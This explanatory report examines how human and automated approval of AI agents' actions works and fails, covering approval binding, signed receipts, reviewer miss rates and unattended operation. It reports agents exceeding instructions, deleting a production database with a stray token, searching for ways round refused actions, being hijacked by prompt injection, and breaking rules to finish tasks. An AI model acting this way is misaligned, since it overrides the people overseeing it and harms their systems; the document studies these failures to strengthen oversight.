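The type of action is the easiest trigger for approval to check, because every tool call names an operation. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, written for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, gives a baseline in which agents read data freely and one reviewer approves low-risk changes. For deletions, financial transactions and messages to outsiders, it calls for stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or a request over a separate channel.

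The type of action alone doesn't distinguish a deletion on a test copy from one in production, so AWS also considers the resource affected and the context of the request, such as the time of day and how often the agent has made similar requests. An agent's twentieth deletion in an hour might need two reviewers instead of the one needed for its first deletion that afternoon.

Reversibility is closer to what people care about. Waghmare and Sufi's policy, for example, would require approval for every change to access rights, even those that look minor. But someone has to know whether an action is reversible, and Sufi often disagreed with the draft ratings he reviewed. A cautious rule would treat a deletion as irreversible unless the executor can find a recent backup that somebody has successfully restored.

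A machine can measure an action's reach by counting the records, servers or customers it affects. A threshold such as "ask before deleting more than 100 records" must apply to a running total, as AP2's budgets do. Otherwise, an agent could delete ten batches of 100 without asking. Counts, like mandates, miss small changes that have large effects.

The agent could also ask for approval when it is unsure. This can catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an instruction with two plausible readings. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, and a hijacked one can claim to be certain. AWS warns that a language model used to rate a request's risk may answer "low" because of untrusted content that it and the agent have both read. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the decision and re-check the model's rating if one is used. By the same reasoning, an agent that is unsure can request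 an extra approval, but it shouldn't skip a required one because it is confident.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working platform that combines these triggers. It lets scientists use coding agents to build workflows (large sets of computing jobs) and run them on shared machines. The agent can read logs and documentation without asking, and can edit files in the user's project folders. Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder always requires approval, because the agent could otherwise change the settings that control its own permissions. Submitting a workflow also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

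That last rule is worth copying because people who are tired of confirming harmless commands will look for a way to switch the prompts off. On this platform, they can do so and still keep the prompt for the most consequential step. The platform has an "autopilot" level with no confirmations, but Thareja and colleagues have not yet moved any class of action to it. Their evaluation consists of case studies, so it doesn't measure how many bad submissions the prompts prevented.

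### Who approves, on what information and for how long?

The approver needs authority over the affected system and some independence from the request, and the agent shouldn't choose the approver. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that the system that checks an approval work out the eligible approvers from its own current policy and reject anyone else's approval, even if the signature is valid. Whoever started the action could never approve it. A policy could also require, for example, two approvals from a group of five.

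AWS recommends that the display show reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences as well as the proposed action, with the key points highlighted so that nobody has to read raw logs. But much of this material comes from the agent. Schrock's proposal lets an agent attach a reason of up to 280 characters, and requires the approver's software to treat it as untrusted text. A good display would separate the agent's explanation from facts that the executor has established. For example, it could attribute "these are inactive test accounts" to the agent and "this command will delete 48,211 records" to a database count.

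An approval can cover one action or a pattern of future ones. AWS calls the second kind a persistent trust grant and would limit each grant to a specific command, resource or form of parameters. Permission to restart the test server is narrow enough to judge in advance, while permission to run any server command effectively ends human oversight of the agent's actions on that server. The riskiest operations should either be ineligible for such grants or require renewed confirmation at fixed intervals.

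Companies usually record the decision in the approval software. In one AWS design, the agent's workflow pauses, an app shows the request to a reviewer, and the app then tells the workflow to continue. AWS recommends logging who decided, when and on what. Such a record is enough for many purposes, but anyone who controls the app may be able to enter a decision that no reviewer made. A signature made with a key that only the approver holds would prevent that.

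### How an approved action can change

A person usually approves a description of an action, and the action may no longer match that description when it runs. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent turns a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into an operation with concrete parameters. Someone who approves "remove inactive customers" has approved the plan, but the eventual command might define "inactive" as no order for six months, which would include people who shop only at Christmas.

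An approval can also become outdated even if the command stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. If the company blocklists the supplier before the agent acts, the command is unchanged, but the approval no longer fits the situation.

Approval binding has to deal with both problems. The following procedure combines elements of several designs:

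1. **Fix the action.** Software writes out the operation, the target, every parameter, the state it expects to find there, and an expiry time. Words such as "latest" or "the usual server" must give way to exact identifiers.
2. **Compute a digest.** A digest is a short fingerprint of the data, and changing any detail of the action produces a different one. The software first puts the data into a standard form, because two programs might otherwise order the same fields differently and get different digests.
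3. **Show the approver that same data.** The display must draw on the exact content behind the digest, never on a separate summary. It must also run on something the agent cannot alter, as with AP2's trusted surface.
4. **Collect a signature.** The approver's key signs the digest together with the name of the executor, the version of the policy, the expiry time and a random number that nobody has used before.
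5. **Check again at the executor.** The executor recomputes the digest from the action it is about to run. It also verifies the signature and the expiry time, and checks that the target is still in the expected state.
6. **Use up the approval.** The executor marks the approval as spent before it acts, and refuses it from then on.

Each item in step 4 prevents a particular misuse. The executor's name stops an approval for the test system from working in production. If the shop tightens its policy from one approver to two, the policy version invalidates approvals given under the old rule. The random number distinguishes two otherwise identical requests, so one approval can't be used for both.

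Schrock's proposal covers most of this procedure but does not require the expected state in step 1. Its minimum description of an action contains the type, target, parameters, agent, policy and time of the request. A company would have to add the state as a parameter and make its executor check it. Zhang and colleagues tie each approval to the current state of the task, so the blocklisting would void the approval for invoice 4711 in their system.

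Step 6 has to be an indivisible operation. If two copies of a request arrived together and the executor checked both before marking either as used, it would carry out the action twice. In each of 100 tests, Wu and colleagues submitted 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one succeeded. The tests used a small program that kept its records in memory, so they show that the rule can work, but not that a large company's systems would follow it.

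If the executor crashes after step 6, the approval still counts as used, even if the action has not yet been carried out. The person may have to approve the same action again, which is annoying but safer than restoring the approval. If the executor restored it after a crash, it might delete or send something twice.

Sometimes the executor cannot complete a check, for instance because it can't reach the list of approvers' keys. Schrock's proposal labels this result "indeterminate", separate from "satisfied" and "refuse". An indeterminate result never counts as approval, but because it is separate from a refusal, the company can tell whether to fix a connection or investigate a bad request.

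### A deployment approved before the branch moved

Suppose the shop's agent has fixed the discount codes and is ready to release the fix. The main copy of the code is a branch called "main", a label that always points to the newest commit. At 14:00, "main" points to commit 7c1e, and Maria, an engineer, receives the request "Deploy main to the order service". She reads the changes and approves the request. At 14:06, a colleague merges a change to the tax calculation, commit b902. At 14:10, the deployment service looks up "main" and releases b902.

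Maria appears to have approved tax code she never saw, although nobody attacked the system and every component worked as designed. The request identified the code by name, and after she approved the request, that name came to refer to different code.

With approval binding, she would sign for a release of commit 7c1e to the live order service, provided that the service is still running version 4.1, before 14:30. Git derives a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so the identifier 7c1e keeps referring to the same code. (Real identifiers are much longer.) What happens next depends on the situation at 14:10:

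| Situation at the deployment service | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent asks to release b902 | Refusal, because the digest differs |
| The agent asks to release 7c1e, and version 4.1 is still running | Release, although "main" has moved on |
| Someone else has already released b902 as version 4.2 | Refusal, because releasing 7c1e would remove the tax change from the live service |
| The service released 7c1e, found errors and went back to 4.1, and the agent tries again at 14:20 | Refusal, because the approval is spent |

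In the last case, the commit, the running version and the time all meet Maria's conditions again. Only the rule that an approval can be used once stops the agent from putting the faulty version back online.

Some development tools already include part of this protection. In GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API*, a customer asked for a way to name the expected commit when a program merges code, so that the merge fails if the branch has moved to another commit. The customer noted that GitHub already had this feature. The field for the expected commit is optional in docs.rs' *Struct roctogen::models::PutPullsMerge*, a reference page for programmers who use GitHub from the language Rust.

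The field helps Maria only if the agent fills it with the commit she approved. If the agent instead looks up the newest commit just before merging and enters that, the check will nearly always pass. It will catch a change made in the fraction of a second after the lookup, but not one made between Maria's reading of the code and the lookup.

Naming the commit may not be enough either, because building a release often involves downloading other people's software libraries, which may have changed since the tests ran. It is safer to build the package once, test it, and have Maria approve its digest. Settings stored outside the code should be tested and approved in the same way, since a new database address can matter more than any line in the release.

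### Effects beyond the approved command

An executor can run exactly the approved command and still cause something that nobody approved. In the invoice example, the database might contain a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when certain data changes. Marking the invoice as paid could cause the trigger to also add a notification. The agent's call would return "success" with no sign of the notification.

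Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch, which compares a command's results with the approval. The approver specifies in advance which changes may remain in the database. EffectMatch then runs the command in a transaction, a provisional set of changes that the database can still cancel. It lists the actual changes and makes them permanent only if they match the approved list. In the example, it would cancel both the notification and the payment status, then stop any later steps that depended on them.

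In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect change that the researchers tried. For 12 tasks, they worked out the permitted changes beforehand from the request and the starting data, then tested 39 combinations of task and introduced fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions. These results are good, but they cover only faults that the researchers chose, in databases whose possible side effects they had mapped.

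EffectMatch depends on being able to hold an action back while checking it. An email or a call to another company's service takes effect as soon as it is sent, so EffectMatch can only record a mismatch and stop further work. The method also needs a complete list of acceptable changes, which is realistic for an invoice but not for a software release, whose effects depend on what thousands of customers do next.

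### Where the check takes place

Schrock distinguishes three levels of enforcement. At the strongest level, the executor itself checks the approval, so nobody can bypass the check without controlling the executor. At the middle level, separate software between the agent and the credential checks the approval. This protects well against mistakes and prompt injection, but an administrator who can change that software can bypass it. At the weakest level, the action runs with or without approval, and the approval serves only as evidence. The proposal requires companies to declare which level they use.

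The prompts in PegasusAI Studio seem closest to the middle level. The agent's own software pauses and asks the user, but the scheduler that starts the jobs identifies them only as the user's jobs. Nothing in the paper suggests that the scheduler checks for an approval.

Many executors cannot check approvals. Railway's servers, for instance, accepted the command to delete PocketOS's database because it came with a valid token. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the token to a separate "custodian" program instead of the agent. The agent proposes one exact operation, and the user signs its digest on their own device. The custodian verifies the signature, uses the token for that operation and returns only the result. A hijacked agent could still propose harmful operations, but it would have no token to steal or reuse.

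Yu and colleagues see the closest precedent in payments, including a European rule called dynamic linking, which ties a customer's approval to a particular amount and payee. In those schemes the customer deals directly with trusted software, whereas in their system an untrusted agent makes the request. Their code adds less than a millisecond per call, excluding the time a person takes to decide. The custodian has to handle the token while using it, so someone who can read the custodian's memory at that moment could copy the token. Preventing that requires special hardware.

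SUDP would have helped PocketOS only if the company had moved every powerful token to the custodian, including the stray one that the agent found.

### Approval with a hardware key

In March 2026 the security key maker Yubico, IBM and the login company Auth0 announced a joint design for high-stakes approvals. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026* lists production deployments and access to sensitive data among its uses, as well as large transfers. IBM's Naveen Kaul, who co-wrote the announcement on Yubico's website, describes how it works:

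1. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it is routine. Routine actions go ahead.
2. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends a request to the responsible person through a separate channel, using a standard called CIBA. CIBA lets someone approve on their own device, such as a phone, something that began on another system.
3. The request includes details, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
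4. To approve, the person physically touches a YubiKey, a small device that stores a secret key and makes signatures with it.

An agent that has taken over a laptop can click a button on the screen, but it can't physically touch a hardware device. A separate channel also keeps the request out of windows the agent controls.

Kaul claims that the design provides "non-repudiation", meaning clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. Whether it does depends on what the key signs. If the key signs only a random number, as in an ordinary login, the signature proves that someone touched the key, but only the companies' records connect that touch to the $500,000 transfer. If it signs a digest of the transfer, the signature itself makes the connection. Kaul doesn't specify what the key signs, whereas Schrock's proposal requires it to sign the digest.

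Yubico (2026) has since moved towards signing the content itself. In July 2026 it released software for its keys with preview support for a web standard, still in development, for signing documents and approvals. Developers can test it now, but its preview status suggests that the details may change.

YubiKeys have no screen, so the person has to trust a phone or computer to show what they are signing. Schrock calls a false display the gravest risk in his proposal, because someone could be shown one action and unknowingly sign another. He would have the approver's signature cover the template that lays out the display. For the highest-value actions, he would also show the main details on a second screen run by someone other than the approval service's operator. Maria might see the commit and the service name on her laptop, and again on her phone in a message from the deployment service. If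 the two differed, she would know not to touch the key.

### Receipts, and what a signature proves

Schrock's proposal also defines a receipt that an outsider can check later, even offline. An auditor could use it without trusting the shop's database, which the shop can edit. The receipt contains the full action, the signed approvals, a record that the executor used them up, and proof that the receipt appears in a tamper-evident log. A refusal is also signed and ends the request, so the record can show who refused.

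The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The August 2026 version is marked as work in progress and expires on 10 February 2027 unless Schrock renews it. His company, EMILIA Protocol, has an interest in its adoption. An independently written program for checking receipts passed all 164 tests it was given in July, but those tests predate the current version. For the newest part, the set of approvals that an executor checks before acting, the only checking program and all 27 test cases come from the project itself.

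According to the draft, a valid signature proves that a particular key approved particular content, but not that the action was safe or legal, or even that it took place. The receipt shows only that the executor used the approval. It can't rule out that an unrelated executor accepted the same approval, since each executor keeps its own list of used approvals.

Linking the key to Maria also requires a directory entry recording that it belongs to her, and the signature is only as trustworthy as that entry. If the operator of the approval service controls the directory, it can't forge Maria's signature, but it could register its own key under her name. Under the draft, the shop should therefore control the directory, or at least countersign every new entry.

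An article on the FIDO Alliance's website goes further than the draft, claiming that touching a YubiKey to approve an agent's change to a database proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". The touch is good evidence that someone was present. If the key signs the digest, it is also good evidence of what the signature covered. But it can't show whether the person read or understood the change.

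A signature also doesn't show whether the approver was pressured. If Maria's boss is standing behind her and wants the release out before a sale starts, her signature will look the same as one she gave freely. Requiring a second approver makes it harder to pressure one person into agreeing, but two people can face the same deadline or collude. Schrock argues that receipts discourage such abuse because they attach names to decisions, though they can't prevent it.

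An attentive and willing approver can still be wrong. If Maria also mistakenly believed that customers may combine two discounts, she would have approved a faulty release even though the signature, the digest and the display were all correct.

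## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Maria's signature can prove which release she approved, but not that she read the request. The most detailed evidence on whether people read such requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code used to show a permission prompt before most commands, which the user could allow or refuse. In August, Anthropic began replacing these prompts for individual and team subscribers with an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic published the figures to justify this change.

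Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for a piece of work. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate can't show that many people approve them by reflex, though Anthropic may be right to infer that they do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

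The rejected plans are also hard to interpret, because a developer may reject a plan for being too complicated or for using a software library they dislike. The 39% is some evidence that people think about plans, but not that they would notice one that deletes a customer database.

### One dangerous prompt per session

A better test is to show people a command that is known to be dangerous. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands:

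| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the reviewer blocked 89.0%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to every prompt would therefore have stopped six more dangerous commands than the reviewer alone, but the testers also had to answer all the harmless prompts.

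A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. People blocked 15% of the commands that the model reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that were hard for the model to judge seem to have been hard for people too.

It also matters whether the person can overrule the reviewer. If testers had had the final say on the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, and had decided the same way, 800 would have gone ahead. Knowing that the reviewer had objected might have made them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence on people who see only the requests that a model has singled out. Participants who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task. One group decided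 on every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant added without asking.

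The 13.6% may be a poor estimate of what Maria would do. The testers weren't protecting their own systems and lost nothing by approving. Maria would also know things a stranger wouldn't, such as which server name belongs to production. But the testers knew someone was assessing their work, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they had nothing to do with the coding task, a model that compares each command with the user's request would have caught them easily. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Accounting for these problems would probably narrow the gap of 75 percentage points for commands of this kind,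 but seems unlikely to close it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the testers' whole decline, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap.

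Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because people approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early on. If the vendor had ended each session after a few prompts, people would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, may be part of the explanation. It can affect someone who is wide awake and has seen only one prompt. Researchers studied it long before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises older work that distinguishes appropriate reliance on a machine from relying on it too much and from ignoring it when it would help. In studies of Android phones, people paid little attention to app permissions and often misunderstood them. Other experiments found that people notice a security warning less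 each time they see it.

Agents make dangerous actions harder to notice because the approver is usually busy with something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, appropriate and safe. In an experiment with 303 people, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

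People describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

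About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, asking for approval should work better for deleting production data than for the average action. But most testers in Anthropic's study approved clearly dangerous commands. Either people are less selective than they believe, or they often can't tell from a command what it will do.

### Prompts that show the consequences

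Some approval requests are almost impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and links 31 to uninformative ones. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation command, but approving it runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. In another 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

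*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows where the file's contents came from.

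The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
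| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs was uncertain. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

Better prompts also take longer to read. Someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 28 more minutes with the best design than with the short description. The extra time is easy to justify for a handful of releases but not for every command.

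Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, and Yan's participants refused about 60% of the excessive actions when they saw all 18. Both figures are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks differed a lot, and so did the share of bad requests. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were bad, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's experiment, so participants were often reminded that something might be wrong. An engineer whose agent misbehaves once in several thousand commands has no such reminder. Anthropic's study is probably closer to ordinary work in how rarely bad requests appeared, although one dangerous prompt per session is still more than most developers see.

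### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, explains how auto mode's reviewer works. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without consulting the reviewer. For most other actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a mistaken agent might argue persuasively for a bad command. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker may have put instructions in them.

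A quick first pass flags any actions that seem suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second pass reduced that to 0.4%, but in a test on dangerous actions it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

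The reviewers' miss rates vary with the test material:

| Reviewer | Test material | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases in which an employee's agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The 1,053 commands in the August study | 11% |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the reviewer | 7% |
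| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections in three attack categories | 0.7% |

The 52 real cases most resemble the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, but the 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people had evidently noticed the danger in those.

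*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found that Claude Code's reviewer missed 81% of unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous operations tasks.

An automated reviewer can misjudge ambiguous instructions because it has to infer what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so they can settle the question immediately if they read the approval prompt.

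Neither a person nor a model can judge effects that a command doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrites the project's source code. In a test that replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with a different model, the reviewer allowed the command because the user had asked for it. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and showing the approver a short report of what changed. This added about half a second to each command that went ahead. The approver in this case was another AI model, but the same report could be shown to a person.

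Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated reviewer switched on. This result is little evidence of what the reviewer contributes, because fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeeded when Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's latest models without it.

### Serious harm in real sessions

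Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. With the automated reviewer, the share was 2.4%.

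These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people used both arrangements equally often and each led to 63 harmful sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the arrangements were equally safe. The systems might flag more automated sessions if, for instance, they treated a blocked command as a warning sign.

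Users also chose their own settings at the time. Developers working on live systems may have preferred manual approval because a mistake there would do more damage, and this would raise manual approval's share of serious harm. The comparison fits the results from the 1,053 testers, but it would be weak evidence alone. A much more informative study would randomly assign similar users to one arrangement or the other and count harm across all their sessions.

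### What people should still approve

Asking people to approve every action drives them to remove the prompts, so the alternative to an automated reviewer is often no review at all. According to the August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that can do almost anything on a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The argument for having a person approve every action is that the person knows what they asked for, so no model has to guess. Anthropic's earlier post concedes that for someone who reads every prompt carefully, moving to an automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

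Asking people to approve every action could make them miss more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the reviewer had to judge every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a model sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. The results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue and on the generous assumption that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

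People could instead approve only plans and the few actions that could do grave damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the ways to go beyond an approve-or-reject prompt. Many users seem to want this too. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026), the 20 students who tried an agent gave it wide freedom in low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others.

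This approach would reduce the number of prompts, but people might still miss the dangerous ones. The testers did badly even early in a session, and Yan's participants were no stricter when they saw fewer requests. Approving a plan also doesn't determine the exact commands that follow. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a rare prompt should show what will change and how that compares with the user's original instructions, and that the approver needs time to read it.

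OpenAI and Anthropic both favour automated review for most work, with people stepping in when needed. In an illustrative OpenAI sample, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required human approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those blocks, and only three actions led to a question for the user. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often, which is consistent with this approach.

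Interrupting an agent only works if the person notices in time, and a deletion can finish in seconds. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. That protects against the reviewer's mistakes as well as the user's, but an agent that has to deploy code needs some access to production.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, because its reviewer reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it. This is sensible advice, but the company's posts don't measure how well people do this. The online shop could measure it by occasionally sending its engineers a realistic request to approve a harmful action, with the deployment service set to block it whatever they answer. If Maria and her colleagues approved most of these requests, the shop would know not to rely on their approval as its main protection.

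## What may an agent do when nobody is there to approve?

Planted requests would show how well Maria judges when she is at her desk, but much of an agent's work happens while she is asleep. Suppose the disk that holds the online shop's order database fills up at 03:00, and customers can no longer place orders. The agent that maintains the database finds that a table of old logs takes up most of the space. Deleting the table would end the outage in seconds, but deletions in production require Maria's approval, and she won't see the request until 08:00.

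| Option | What the agent does at 03:00 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Keeps the request open until Maria answers | Five hours without orders |
| Stop | Ends the job and leaves a report | The same outage, and perhaps half-finished work |
| Ask a second approver | Calls the engineer on duty | Someone tired decides about a system they may not know well |
| Take a reversible substitute | Enlarges the disk | A higher hosting bill, and the logs keep growing |
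| Use emergency rules | Deletes the table, and Maria reviews the deletion later | The review can't bring the table back |

If the shop sells $2,000 worth of goods an hour at night, waiting costs up to $10,000, less whatever customers buy when they return. If the deletion has a 5% chance of destroying records worth $100,000, its expected cost is $5,000, so deleting looks better than waiting. But if an engineer answers within 15 minutes, asking costs only about $500 in lost sales, and a bigger disk may cost less than that. The agent has to choose between deleting and waiting only if the shop has arranged neither the engineer nor the disk.

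### Waiting, stopping and asking someone else

A waiting request needs rules for how the wait ends. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' actions in which a person's answer, a timeout or new information can end the wait. After an approval, the system evaluates the action again before running it. If a colleague has enlarged the disk by 07:30, the agent may not need to delete anything when Maria says "yes" at 08:00. The shop should treat a timeout as a refusal, so that the agent doesn't go ahead just because nobody answered.

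The rest of the job has to wait too. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

Several agents may also be waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available only now and then and can answer at most one question at a time, so the best choice for one agent depends on what the others need. If Maria finds twelve questions in the morning, the one about the outage should be near the top.

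Stopping avoids the queue, but refusing an action does not necessarily stop the agent. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a Claude Code setting for unattended work that denies every call that would normally prompt the user. The session never waits for input, but the agent can carry on with other steps. Unattended runs that use the automated reviewer also continue after repeated blocks, because there is no user to ask. Continuing is useful if the agent can finish the rest of its work. But it also gives the agent time to look for a way around the refusal, as the PocketOS agent did when its login details failed, so the shop should end the job after some refusals.

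The software also has to detect when nobody is there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) would treat work as watched only if it began with a message marked as typed by a person. Scheduled jobs and messages from other agents don't carry that mark. The rule seems sensible, but a person can type a request and then leave, and the work would still count as watched.

A second approver doesn't have to be human. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a suspended agent that can wait for a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a stand-in that answers a coding agent's questions during unsupervised runs. The stand-in can accept or reject a request but not reword it, and it leaves the request open if its confidence is below 0.6. A person later reviews every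 answer, and if they reject one, the agent must undo what it built on that answer before the work can proceed. This suits unreleased code, but a later rejection would not restore the log table.

A reversible substitute is often the best option, provided it solves the problem. Renaming the table instead of deleting it is easy to undo but frees no space. Enlarging the disk adds space, but cloud providers usually don't let customers shrink it again, so the customer keeps paying for the larger disk. If the agent copies the table elsewhere before deleting it, only the data in the copy can be restored.

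### Emergency changes

Companies already have procedures for staff who can't wait for normal approval. ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, distinguishes three kinds of change. Standard changes are routine, and managers approve them in advance as a class. Normal changes need individual approval. Emergency changes are too urgent for the normal process, so a smaller group or a manager on duty can approve them, and staff may complete the records afterwards. Some companies also keep "break-glass" accounts, which give staff unusually wide access in a crisis. Using one typically sets off an alert, and someone later reviews what happened.

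These procedures depend on staff not calling every inconvenience an emergency. An employee who does may have to explain it to a manager the next day. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that agents face no such penalties and have no career or reputation to protect.

Some evidence suggests that agents misuse emergency options. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete fully only by breaking a rule. The approvers were away and the agents could not contact them, so the only acceptable outcome was to stop short and report. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. The share rose to 43.6% when the software prompted them to finish the task and to continue whenever they stopped early.

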